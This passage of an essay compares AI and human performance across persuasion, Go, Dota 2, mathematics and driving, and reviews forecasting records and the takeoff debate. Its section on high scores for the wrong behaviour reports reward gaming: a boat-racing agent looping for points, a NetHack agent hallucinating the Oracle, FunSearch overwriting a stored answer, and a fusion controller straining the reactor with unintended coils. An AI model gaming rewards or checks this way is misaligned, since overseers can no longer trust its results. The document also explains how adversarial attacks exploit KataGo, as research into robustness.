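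Another experiment measured donations, which are a stronger test of persuasion than ratings. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The canvassers normally work face to face, so they may have been less persuasive in text.

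The AI that beat every expert in a 14-minute conversation had little lasting influence. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again 5 to 10 months later, its effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Covert persuasion had even less effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot quietly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Among 3,160 people, this moved opinion by about 1 point over eight weeks, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation.

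Human scoring also makes improvement hard to detect. Coaching seemed to raise the debaters' effect by 1 point, but after 1,081 more conversations, about 250 hours of talk, Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether that gain was real. A developer testing whether a new version of a chatbot is slightly more persuasive would face the same problem.

### Specialists and general models

Most of the systems that passed the narrow tests in this section have broader abilities. GPT-6 Astra can solve a FrontierMath problem, write a program and discuss immigration policy, whereas AlphaZero had to be trained separately for each board game.

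AlphaProof, described by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), is the closest thing in mathematics to AlphaZero. It treats a proof as a game in which each move is a line of Lean, and Lean checks whether the proof is complete. To give it practice, a language model translated about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. For the hardest olympiad problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of the problem and trained on those before returning to the original. Some variants were easy enough to solve, so it could learn from them even when the original was out of reach. This extra training is also why it took three days on those problems.

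A year later, general models needed none of this setup. They read the olympiad problems and wrote their proofs in English, while people had to translate the problems into Lean for AlphaProof. Something similar happened in programming. OpenAI prepared a version of its o1 model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with hand-designed strategies for choosing which programs to submit, and it scored 213 points. On the same problems, o3 scored 396 without those strategies, above the gold medal threshold.

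This makes training time harder to define. Eight days of reinforcement learning can turn a pretrained model into a strong competitor at mathematics, but only after a much longer run that also prepared it for thousands of other tasks. After that run, one more skill may take little extra training, or even none, as persuasion suggests. Specialized systems still contributed to the general models' success. Lean checked each step for Alpöge and Claude as reliably as it had for AlphaProof.

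### Are checkable and open-ended tasks drawing apart?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, such as choosing a research direction. If they are right, the speed of progress in mathematics and programming is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve at most other work.

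Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a test published in August 2026. Its researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.

The timing of recent progress also fits this pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in skills that can't be checked automatically. It found no speed-up on another benchmark, for which developers had done less reinforcement learning, but there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

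METR's November tasks included some that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Still, the best models' test designs had gone from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though that bar must be lower than being useful to METR. Models can therefore improve at tasks that need judgement even while the gap between these and verifiable tasks widens.

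Real work inside AI companies lies somewhere between the two kinds of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises the results that OpenAI reported for its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents finished 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Those failures are hard to explain by verifiability alone, because a program can test inference code and measure its speed. A task's size, unfamiliar surroundings and dependence on other people's code may matter as much as how easy the result is to check.

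*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same report to argue that the gap is large and growing. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, the benchmark trend implies a horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own staff's tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derives the benchmark horizons indirectly, by converting scores on other tests. OpenAI's staff may also hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hide progress just as Tesla owners trying harder roads would.

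Two of the cases above are evidence against the chasm. Olympiad proofs in English can't be checked automatically, but general models won gold with them in 2025. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's entry, said at the time that the team had gone beyond training on clear-cut, verifiable rewards. Persuasion can't be checked automatically either, and AI systems already beat the experts at it.

Persuasion does have a clear measure, since paying enough participants will show which of two persuaders is better. Comparing two research directions can mean waiting years to see where each one leads. AI still seems to trail experts mainly in skills where good feedback is slow or where experts disagree about what counts as good. The term "open-ended" groups these skills with ones that are merely expensive to score, such as persuasion.

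It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing than whether it exists. The August test covered two papers at one moment, so it could not measure a trend. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it with better models. Progress on checkable tasks can be compared on a common scale, time horizons, but judgement has no equivalent, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in judgement to remain difficult to establish.

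## Does a superhuman average hide weaknesses?

KataGo is far stronger at Go than any human, but it loses almost every game to a program that amateurs can beat. That program wins only because it was trained to exploit one weakness in KataGo. OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 program, won nearly all its games against the public but lost repeatedly to a few teams. Other systems have a different problem. They learn to get excellent scores without learning the behaviour that the scores were supposed to measure.

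### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but the attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's own network, which anyone can download for free. To give the attacker some early wins, the researchers started it against an old, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

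The first attack relied on the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After only 20 GPU-days of training, it won 99.9% of games against a KataGo that played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

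They trained a new attacker against the version with this rule, and it found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human would see the danger in time, but KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

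This **cyclic attack** won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

By the Elo formula, the attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 points. That lead should make the attacker far stronger than any human, but amateurs beat it. Elo ratings put all players on one scale, which can't fit these results because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker.

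People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from records of the attacker's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other players have since used the trick against four other strong Go programs.

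In ordinary play, the best human still needs a head start to beat KataGo. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with two extra stones, according to 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The conditions also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

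### Three attempts at a defence

David Wu, KataGo's developer, started to repair the weakness in December 2022. He started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions where the trick was already under way. Soon the original attacker won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

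Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of Wu's repair and two other defences. For one, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. For the other, they trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. They chose a transformer because KataGo's network combines information from small neighbouring areas, and Wu suspected that this taught it a local test for whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. With deep search, the transformer program played at about the level of the best humans.

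New attackers beat all three:

| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's repair, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Wu's repair, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Wu's repair, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by the last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
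| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from taking a stone back. The cyclic attacks were mostly variations in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences don't make the attack harder for a person to stop, but each defended program had apparently learned to recognise particular rings instead of rings in general.

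The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 simulations won only 27% at 65,536. By the end of the arms race, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers. But training each new attacker took far less computing power than training the program it beat.

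The weakness seems to have persisted since then. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists it among the flaws of programs trained the way AlphaZero was. In August 2026 Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by playing chaotically and pretending to be stupid, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start (凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026)). He also said that he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this at the time. That is plausible, since the trick works on several similar programs, but nobody has tried it on AlphaGo.

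### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI Five played the public in April 2019, soon after it had beaten the world champions at Dota 2. OpenAI already had a reason to expect weaknesses. A professional had called its earlier one-on-one program "unbeatable", but in 2017 OpenAI let people at an event try to beat that program by any means they liked. They played over 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*. In one, a player got dozens of the game's computer-controlled soldiers to chase them, a situation very different from anything in the program's training.

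Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 7,215 games and lost 42 over about three days, a win rate of 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, according to Packt Hub. Without these, its win rate was still 99.0%. The first human victory came after 459 games (GamesBeat), when a professional team from Thailand won in 45 minutes.

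Four teams account for at least 19 of the bots' 42 losses, as one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. The team with ten wins got them in a row by split-pushing, which means attacking different parts of the map at once instead of fighting as a group (ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*). Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had almost certainly found a real weakness.

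Before the event, the AI researcher Alex Irpan (2019) predicted that some team would eventually win if enough teams tried. The event ended before other teams had much time to copy the successful strategy. If it had lasted another month, the average might have been much lower.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

A program's average win rate depends on whom it plays. If a share qᵢ of its games are against opponent i, and it beats that opponent with probability wᵢ, then

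average = Σ qᵢwᵢ, while worst case = the smallest wᵢ.

Suppose a program beats ordinary players 99.9% of the time and people who know its weakness 3% of the time. If one opponent in 1,000 knows the weakness, its average win rate is 99.8%. If half of its opponents know the weakness, the average is 51%, although the program has not changed. We would learn almost nothing about the 3% win rate by testing the program against ordinary players.

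In theory, an idealised form of self-play finds a policy with no weakness that an opponent could exploit in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. But real training covers only a tiny part of the roughly 10^172 possible positions in Go. It tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, because copies of the program exploit them and later versions learn to defend, but it leaves those that a copy would not find.

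A copy of KataGo would probably struggle to find the cyclic attack because it shares KataGo's misjudgement. When KataGo gives itself a 99% chance of winning, a copy playing the other side would put its own chance at about 1%. It would avoid such positions and so rarely discover that it could win from them. Tseng and colleagues also think that playing only one opponent of equal strength discourages exploration, though they have not shown that self-play causes the weakness. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did. Such variety also made racing drones less likely to collide, but it takes more computing power.

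Programs that play games other than Go have this problem too. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play programs on small games, mostly simple forms of poker, by removing some of the programs' legal moves. Removing carefully chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a related game with 5,531 states. More training didn't help the programs recover. This is weaker evidence than the Go attacks, because a real opponent can't remove a player's legal moves.

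### High scores for the wrong behaviour

A system can also do badly by maximising exactly what its designers told it to. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, many of them failures of this kind.

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for scoring points, expecting that a high score would mean finishing the race ahead of the other boats. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, even though its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race.

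In NetHack, a dungeon game, researchers rewarded a program for standing next to a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. It succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of games, but the researchers watched it play and saw that it usually stayed on the first level. There it killed and ate a yellow mould, which made its character hallucinate. Hallucination gives every monster a random appearance, so eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle and the program got its reward. No earlier program had found this loophole. The researchers think theirs did because it explored more effectively, which suggests that stronger systems may find more loopholes.

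In the third case, researchers trained a program to control the hot plasma in a real fusion reactor in Switzerland by adjusting its magnetic coils. The program kept the plasma stable, but it used coils meant for something else and put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. Nobody had written a rule against this because human engineers already knew not to do it. The physicists were impressed but asked the team not to do it again. The team removed the program's access to those coils and retrained it, and the new version worked without the strain.

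Automatic checking doesn't fully solve the problem, because the check can have loopholes too. FunSearch, a DeepMind system that writes programs to solve mathematical problems, once found where the computer stored the correct answer and changed it to something easier to match.

### Rare flaws or an exaggerated claim?

KataGo's defenders can point out that its weakness is rare. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the weakness before they did. Finding the cyclic attack took thousands of GPU-days and a frozen copy of KataGo to practise against. No one can practise day and night against an unchanging human champion, so we don't know how many weaknesses the same test would reveal in one.

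Humans have blind spots too. Top poker players long avoided bets as large as Libratus's because they associated them with bad players, but after losing to Libratus, professionals adopted such bets. Even a novice can learn to stop the cyclic attack from a short explanation, whereas KataGo doesn't learn between games, so the attack keeps working until someone retrains it.

Developers can usually fix a particular flaw once they know about it. One rule stopped the passing trick, and removing access to some coils protected the reactor. It's less clear that they can fix a whole class of flaws. In a discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the researchers' post about the attack, one commenter compared retraining KataGo to squeezing a balloon, which only moves the bulge elsewhere. But Tseng and colleagues think training against enough different attacks might work. The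 main difficulty is finding those attacks, since the attackers' training in the arms race took 18 times as much computing power as KataGo's.

The evidence supports using "superhuman" more narrowly. KataGo is superhuman on average but not robustly so. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, but in a version with 17 playable characters instead of more than a hundred, and some teams could beat it repeatedly.

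### When the worst case matters

For many uses, good average performance is enough. A Go player who studies with KataGo loses nothing if the engine misjudges strange rings of stones that never come up in human games. If a program proposes mathematical proofs, a reliable checker can reject the bad ones.

The worst case matters when someone can profit from causing it. People trying to get past a fraud detector or a computer network's defences will look for situations where it fails, and will reuse any they find. They may not need access to the system itself, because an attack developed on one program can work on another. The original cyclic attacker, trained only against KataGo, beat the Go program Leela Zero in 6% of games, and humans then used the same attack against Leela Zero more reliably.

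A weakness also matters when a single failure is very harmful, even if nobody causes it on purpose. Waymo's cars drove into roadworks that no one had designed to confuse them. Every car in such a fleet runs the same software, so the cars usually share the same flaws, whereas human drivers make different mistakes.

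## How well did people predict when machines would overtake humans?

In 2014 a leading Go programmer thought machines would take about ten more years to beat the best players, but they took two. Leaders at Google and Tesla promised that driverless cars would arrive years earlier than they did. The wider record only partly supports the pattern these cases suggest, that people forecast bounded skills too late and driving too early. Researchers surveyed in 2016 were nearly right about poker and running robots, but their forecasts were too early for StarCraft and probably decades too late for mathematics.

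### Five milestones and their conditions

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers on when each of 32 tasks would become feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent gave three dates or three probabilities per task. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The forecast is the date when the average curve reaches a 50% probability.

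Between 24 and 42 people answered each of the five questions below. Several of these milestones are harder than the feats they bring to mind:

- In Go, a program had to beat the best players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey, so the condition was what made this a forecast at all. The survey put Lee's lifetime total at about 50,000 games. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used 98 times as many.
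- In StarCraft II, a program had to beat the best humans at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". AlphaStar reached the game's top division but did not beat the best human, and it received data about the units directly from the game.
- The poker question was simply "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker". Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, though not in that tournament.
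- A robot had to beat the fastest humans in "a 5 kilometer race through city streets using a bipedal robot body". Honor's robot ran a half-marathon in April 2026 at an average of just under 12 minutes per 5 kilometres, which is faster than the human record for 5 kilometres alone.
- In mathematics, machines had to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for today's top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis easily meets the standard of quality. But a mathematician guided Claude's approach, and the conjecture was 167 years old.

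*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a later survey of 2,778 researchers, which repeated the mathematics question in 2023 and got a forecast of 22 years. The survey also asked when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, "without more input from humans", and the forecast was 27 years, or about 2050. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved three years after the survey. Because Alpöge gave guidance, the condition was not strictly met, but even if an unaided solution took another ten years, the forecast would be 14 years too late.

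### Go in 2014 and the olympiad in 2021

Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, gave the ten-year estimate to Wired in May 2014, adding that he did not like making predictions. The blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) quotes the article, which included a warning that even ten years might be too optimistic.

The same article mentions a much better forecast from 2007, when Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, also said that machines would need about ten years to beat the best humans at Go. He was right about the date, but he doubted that Monte Carlo search, which AlphaGo relied on, would play a significant role.

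In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how suddenly general AI will arrive, discussed whether an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives his estimate as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025).

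Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought an AI was unlikely to win gold, but Yudkowsky did slightly better. He gave it a 16% probability and Christiano gave it 8%, so the win was log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits. A play-money prediction market on the same question was closer. One trader reported betting its estimate down from 58% to 40%.

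Christiano was wrong about gold, but he gave an even lower chance, 4%, that an AI would solve the hardest problem of an olympiad, and that did not happen in 2024 or 2025. Problem 6 would normally count as the hardest, but problem 3 would count instead if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. This exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but not problem 3. In 2025 neither of the two gold-level models solved problem 6.

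### Promises about cars

In September 2012, when California passed a law on driverless cars, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people could experience them within five years. In 2017 Waymo began offering rides to selected residents of the Phoenix area, but with an employee behind the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the public there in 2020.

Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said in a 2015 talk that his eldest son was 11 and would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years. He said his team was committed to making sure his son did not get one. When that time was up, in late 2019, only a small group of people near Phoenix could ride in a car without a driver.

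In October 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but the company missed that deadline. In April 2019 he said that more than a million Teslas would be able to work as driverless taxis in 2020. Tesla's taxi service did not begin until June 2025, and by December 2026 it had just over 1,300 cars by one count.

A two-year error matters more in a one-year forecast than in a twelve-year one, so the last column below divides the forecast wait by the actual wait. A ratio above 1 means the predicted date was too late, and a ratio below 1 means it was too early.

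| Milestone | Date made | Forecast | What happened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program beats a top Go player (Hsu) | 2007 | About 2017 | March 2016 | 1.1 |
| Program beats a top Go player (Coulom) | May 2014 | About 2024 | March 2016 | 5.5 |
| Go, with a human number of games | Mid-2016 | 2034 | No known case | Not yet due |
| StarCraft II, from video | Mid-2016 | 2022 | No known case | Below 0.6 |
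| World Series of Poker standard | Mid-2016 | 2020 | 2019 | 1.2 |
| Robot outruns humans over 5 km | Mid-2016 | 2028 | April 2026, in a longer race | 1.2 |
| Publishable mathematics | Mid-2016 | 2060 | November 2026, with human guidance | About 4 |
| Long-unsolved mathematical problem | October 2023 | 2050 | November 2026, with human guidance | About 9 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | November 2021 | 8% and at least 16% | July 2025 | None, as these are odds |
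| Ordinary people ride in driverless cars | September 2012 | By 2017 | 2020, near Phoenix | 0.6 |
| Tesla drives itself across the United States | October 2016 | End of 2017 | Missed | Below 1 |
| A million Tesla robotaxis | April 2019 | 2020 | About 1,300 by December 2026 | Below 0.3 |
| Machines drive trucks better and more cheaply than people | Mid-2016 | 2027 | Open | Not yet due |

### Were forecasts for bounded skills really too late?

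Coulom's estimate became well known because it was so far off. Hsu's forecast and Yamashita's 2011 prediction of superhuman Go within four years attracted less attention because they were roughly right. A fairer test uses every forecast on a list drawn up in advance.

Levermore (2023) compared forecasts with outcomes for the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey. The researchers' probabilities implied that about nine should have happened by February 2023, and Levermore judged that ten had, which suggests the forecasts had no overall bias. Progress had been faster than forecast in writing text and code, but slower in games and robotics. Games are the most bounded skills, so their slower progress is the opposite of the supposed pattern, in which bounded skills improve faster than forecast.

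Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the researchers gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Someone who gave every task the same 31% chance would have scored almost the same, but they would have needed to know in advance that about ten of the 32 would happen.

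The 2022 survey looks much worse. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared its forecasts with events up to 2023 and found that nine milestones had come earlier than expected. It found none that had come later, but the earliest forecast in its table was for 2024, so none could have been late yet. The stronger evidence is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. If the 32 forecasts had been well judged, there should have been only about three such surprises.

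Three of the nine had already happened before the survey. The researchers forecast 2027 for poker, eight years after Pluribus. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later. People who always say "about six years" will be right when the event is about six years away, but after that their forecasts will be too late.

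The wording of a question can also change whether a forecast is too early or too late. The 2034 forecast for Go, with training limited to a human number of games, combines answers to two versions of the question. Researchers asked only for the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 8.5 years, or about the end of 2024. That forecast was too early, because no known program had met the condition by then. The combined forecast is still unresolved.

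Long forecasts are also harder to check. By 2026 we may already know that a forecast of 2060 was too late, but we can't know that it was too early until 2060 has passed. Most of the promises about cars were for one to five years ahead, so they have had plenty of time to fail. Part of the contrast between mathematics and driving therefore comes from comparing long forecasts with short ones.

### Were forecasts for driving really too early?

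The people who promised self-driving cars also had something to gain. Tesla sold customers a self-driving package years before the cars could drive themselves, and optimistic dates can help a company attract money and engineers. The researchers in the 2016 survey, who mostly worked at universities, expected machines to be able to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027, about 11 years away. A few months later, Musk promised a self-driving trip across the country within 14 months. The two tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the familiar promises were more optimistic than expert opinion.

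The researchers may still have been too optimistic. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that forecasts made in 2022 and 2023 gave a later date for machines to overtake truck drivers than the forecast made in 2016. Other people had underestimated machines' progress at driving. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that is very hard to program. By 2010 Google's cars were driving themselves in city traffic with a person ready to take over.

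A larger difficulty is that people judge games by a first victory and driving by a dependable service. If driving were judged by a first demonstration, Brin's five-year forecast would have been slightly too late, because a blind man rode alone through Austin in a self-driving car in 2015, three years after Brin spoke. If Go programs had to win dependably against every opponent, Coulom's ten-year forecast would have been too short, because KataGo still lost to specially trained attackers in 2024.

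Tesla's promises remain far too early under either standard. The forecasts for mathematics look far too late unless the conditions about autonomy prove extremely hard to meet. So the pattern holds for some of the largest errors. I would not use it as a general rule, though, because forecasts for poker and running were good and those for StarCraft were wrong in the other direction.

### Signs that were visible at the time

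Long before 2014, Go programs could be scored automatically and tested with few resources, so forecasters could not use those two features to predict when a program would overtake humans. Funding changed when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and DeepMind later gave AlphaGo a much larger team than its rivals had. A commenter on *The Mystery of Go* expected programs to need another ten years, but was unsure because so little money went into Go research. Another commenter asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, but did not expect them to match the best programs. A forecaster could have asked what a rich laboratory might achieve with this method, instead of extrapolating from the progress of small teams.

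Mathematics was in a similar position in 2021. A computer could check formal proofs, and a failed attempt used only computing time. Christiano noted that investment in theorem proving had been low and that there was almost no trend to extend. Both are reasons to predict a wide range of dates. Slow progress on a problem is weak evidence that it is hard if few people have worked on it.

AI may fail to master even an easily scored game if the game attracts too little money or interest. In 2016 the surveyed researchers were 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds within about six years. According to Alexander, it still had not done so in 2023. Perhaps no major laboratory tried hard enough. The survey asked only whether a major laboratory could succeed if it chose to, so the researchers may have been right.

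Self-driving research was well funded but lacked the other advantages. Real-world trials were slow, no program could fully score a drive, and the public would tolerate very few serious failures. Anyone who heard Brin's or Musk's predictions could have asked how far the cars drove between failures and how far apart those failures would need to be.

Yudkowsky expected a delay for a different reason. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he thought governments would hold back self-driving cars even after the technology worked. Government permission would then be another sign to watch, although Waymo's history suggests that reliability was the larger problem before 2020.

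These signs are easier to spot in hindsight, and they would not have predicted persuasion, where chatbots surpassed the experts without an automatic score or cheap trials. They are also more useful for predicting the order in which machines will overtake humans at different skills than for predicting the dates. The 2016 researchers had some sense of the order, since the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks. In 2022, the tasks that researchers expected AI to master soonest had almost no relationship to those it mastered soonest, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2.

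## Does fast progress in one skill show that general AI will advance as fast?

AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to go from random moves to surpassing the program that beat Lee Sedol. Since 2017 people have argued over what this implies about **takeoff**, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some expect takeoff to last hours or months, and others expect many years. A Go program is weak evidence for either view because it can only play Go. But AI systems now do part of the work of building better AI. If AI systems can master AI research as quickly as they mastered Go, a fast gain in that one skill could speed up progress in all the others.

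### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to transform the world over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did, with many people contributing inventions. Yudkowsky expected AI to become far smarter than people within a few hours to a few years, partly by improving its own design. Both sides call this sudden takeoff "foom".

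Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued in October 2017 that the new program favoured his side. His argument has four steps:

1. AlphaGo Zero had a simple design and learned nothing from people, yet it played better than versions that had studied human games. On Hanson's view, as Yudkowsky understood it, accumulated human knowledge should have prevented such rapid gains.
2. One laboratory pulled far ahead. Hanson had expected AI companies to depend on specialised parts from many other companies, which would keep any one of them from getting a large lead.
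3. Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than every human in about two years. People made these improvements, so AI doesn't need to improve itself for progress to be very fast.
4. AlphaGo Zero lacked whatever makes humans good at so many things. If progress could be this fast and simple without that ability, Yudkowsky saw little reason to expect general AI to be slow and to need help from a whole economy.

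The first step is true of Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned quickly mainly because it played so many games at once. It may not have learned more from each game than people did.

DeepMind's lead was also short. By 2019 Facebook had reproduced AlphaZero, and KataGo had surpassed Facebook's version with far less computing power. Even so, a lead of a year or two could be decisive if the leader's AI improved as much in days as Go programs did.

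The third step is accurate for the period it covers, but programs had already taken about three decades to get from beginner to strong amateur. Hanson replied mostly to the fourth step, which goes from narrow AI to general AI.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepted that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outdo the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy.

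In his view, computer scientists had spent decades finding simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, and AlphaGo Zero was another one. Computers sort lists far better than we do, for instance, and linear regression makes better predictions using little more than matrix arithmetic. Going from N such tools to N + 1 was too small a change to show that one more would complete a general AI.

Hanson also thought that broad systems need a lot of complex detail. Programmers solve most real problems by combining many simple tools, and their main difficulty is managing the combination. A better basic design can greatly improve a program that does one thing, but it matters much less in a large system with thousands of parts. Hanson thought AI progress, averaged over all tasks, had been so slow that reaching human level might take centuries.

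He said the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both powerful and broad, such as the human brain and, once they exist, general AI systems. A reader who leaned towards Hanson's side proposed a similar test, and would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI systems kept getting more capable without getting more complex.

In 2021, Yudkowsky said he would find AI less alarming and change his view of takeoff if human brains were mainly larger versions of chimpanzee brains, so that greater size predictably brought more ability. He thinks human brains work by better methods instead. Otherwise, he mostly described evidence that would count against his opponents.

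### What language models add

General language models have made Hanson's position harder to defend. A single network with a fairly simple basic design, trained to predict text, can write programs, prove theorems and argue about politics. Hanson's view would have led us to expect each of these skills to need many parts of its own. OpenAI's general o3 model also did better at programming contests than a version of o1 that used hand-designed contest strategies.

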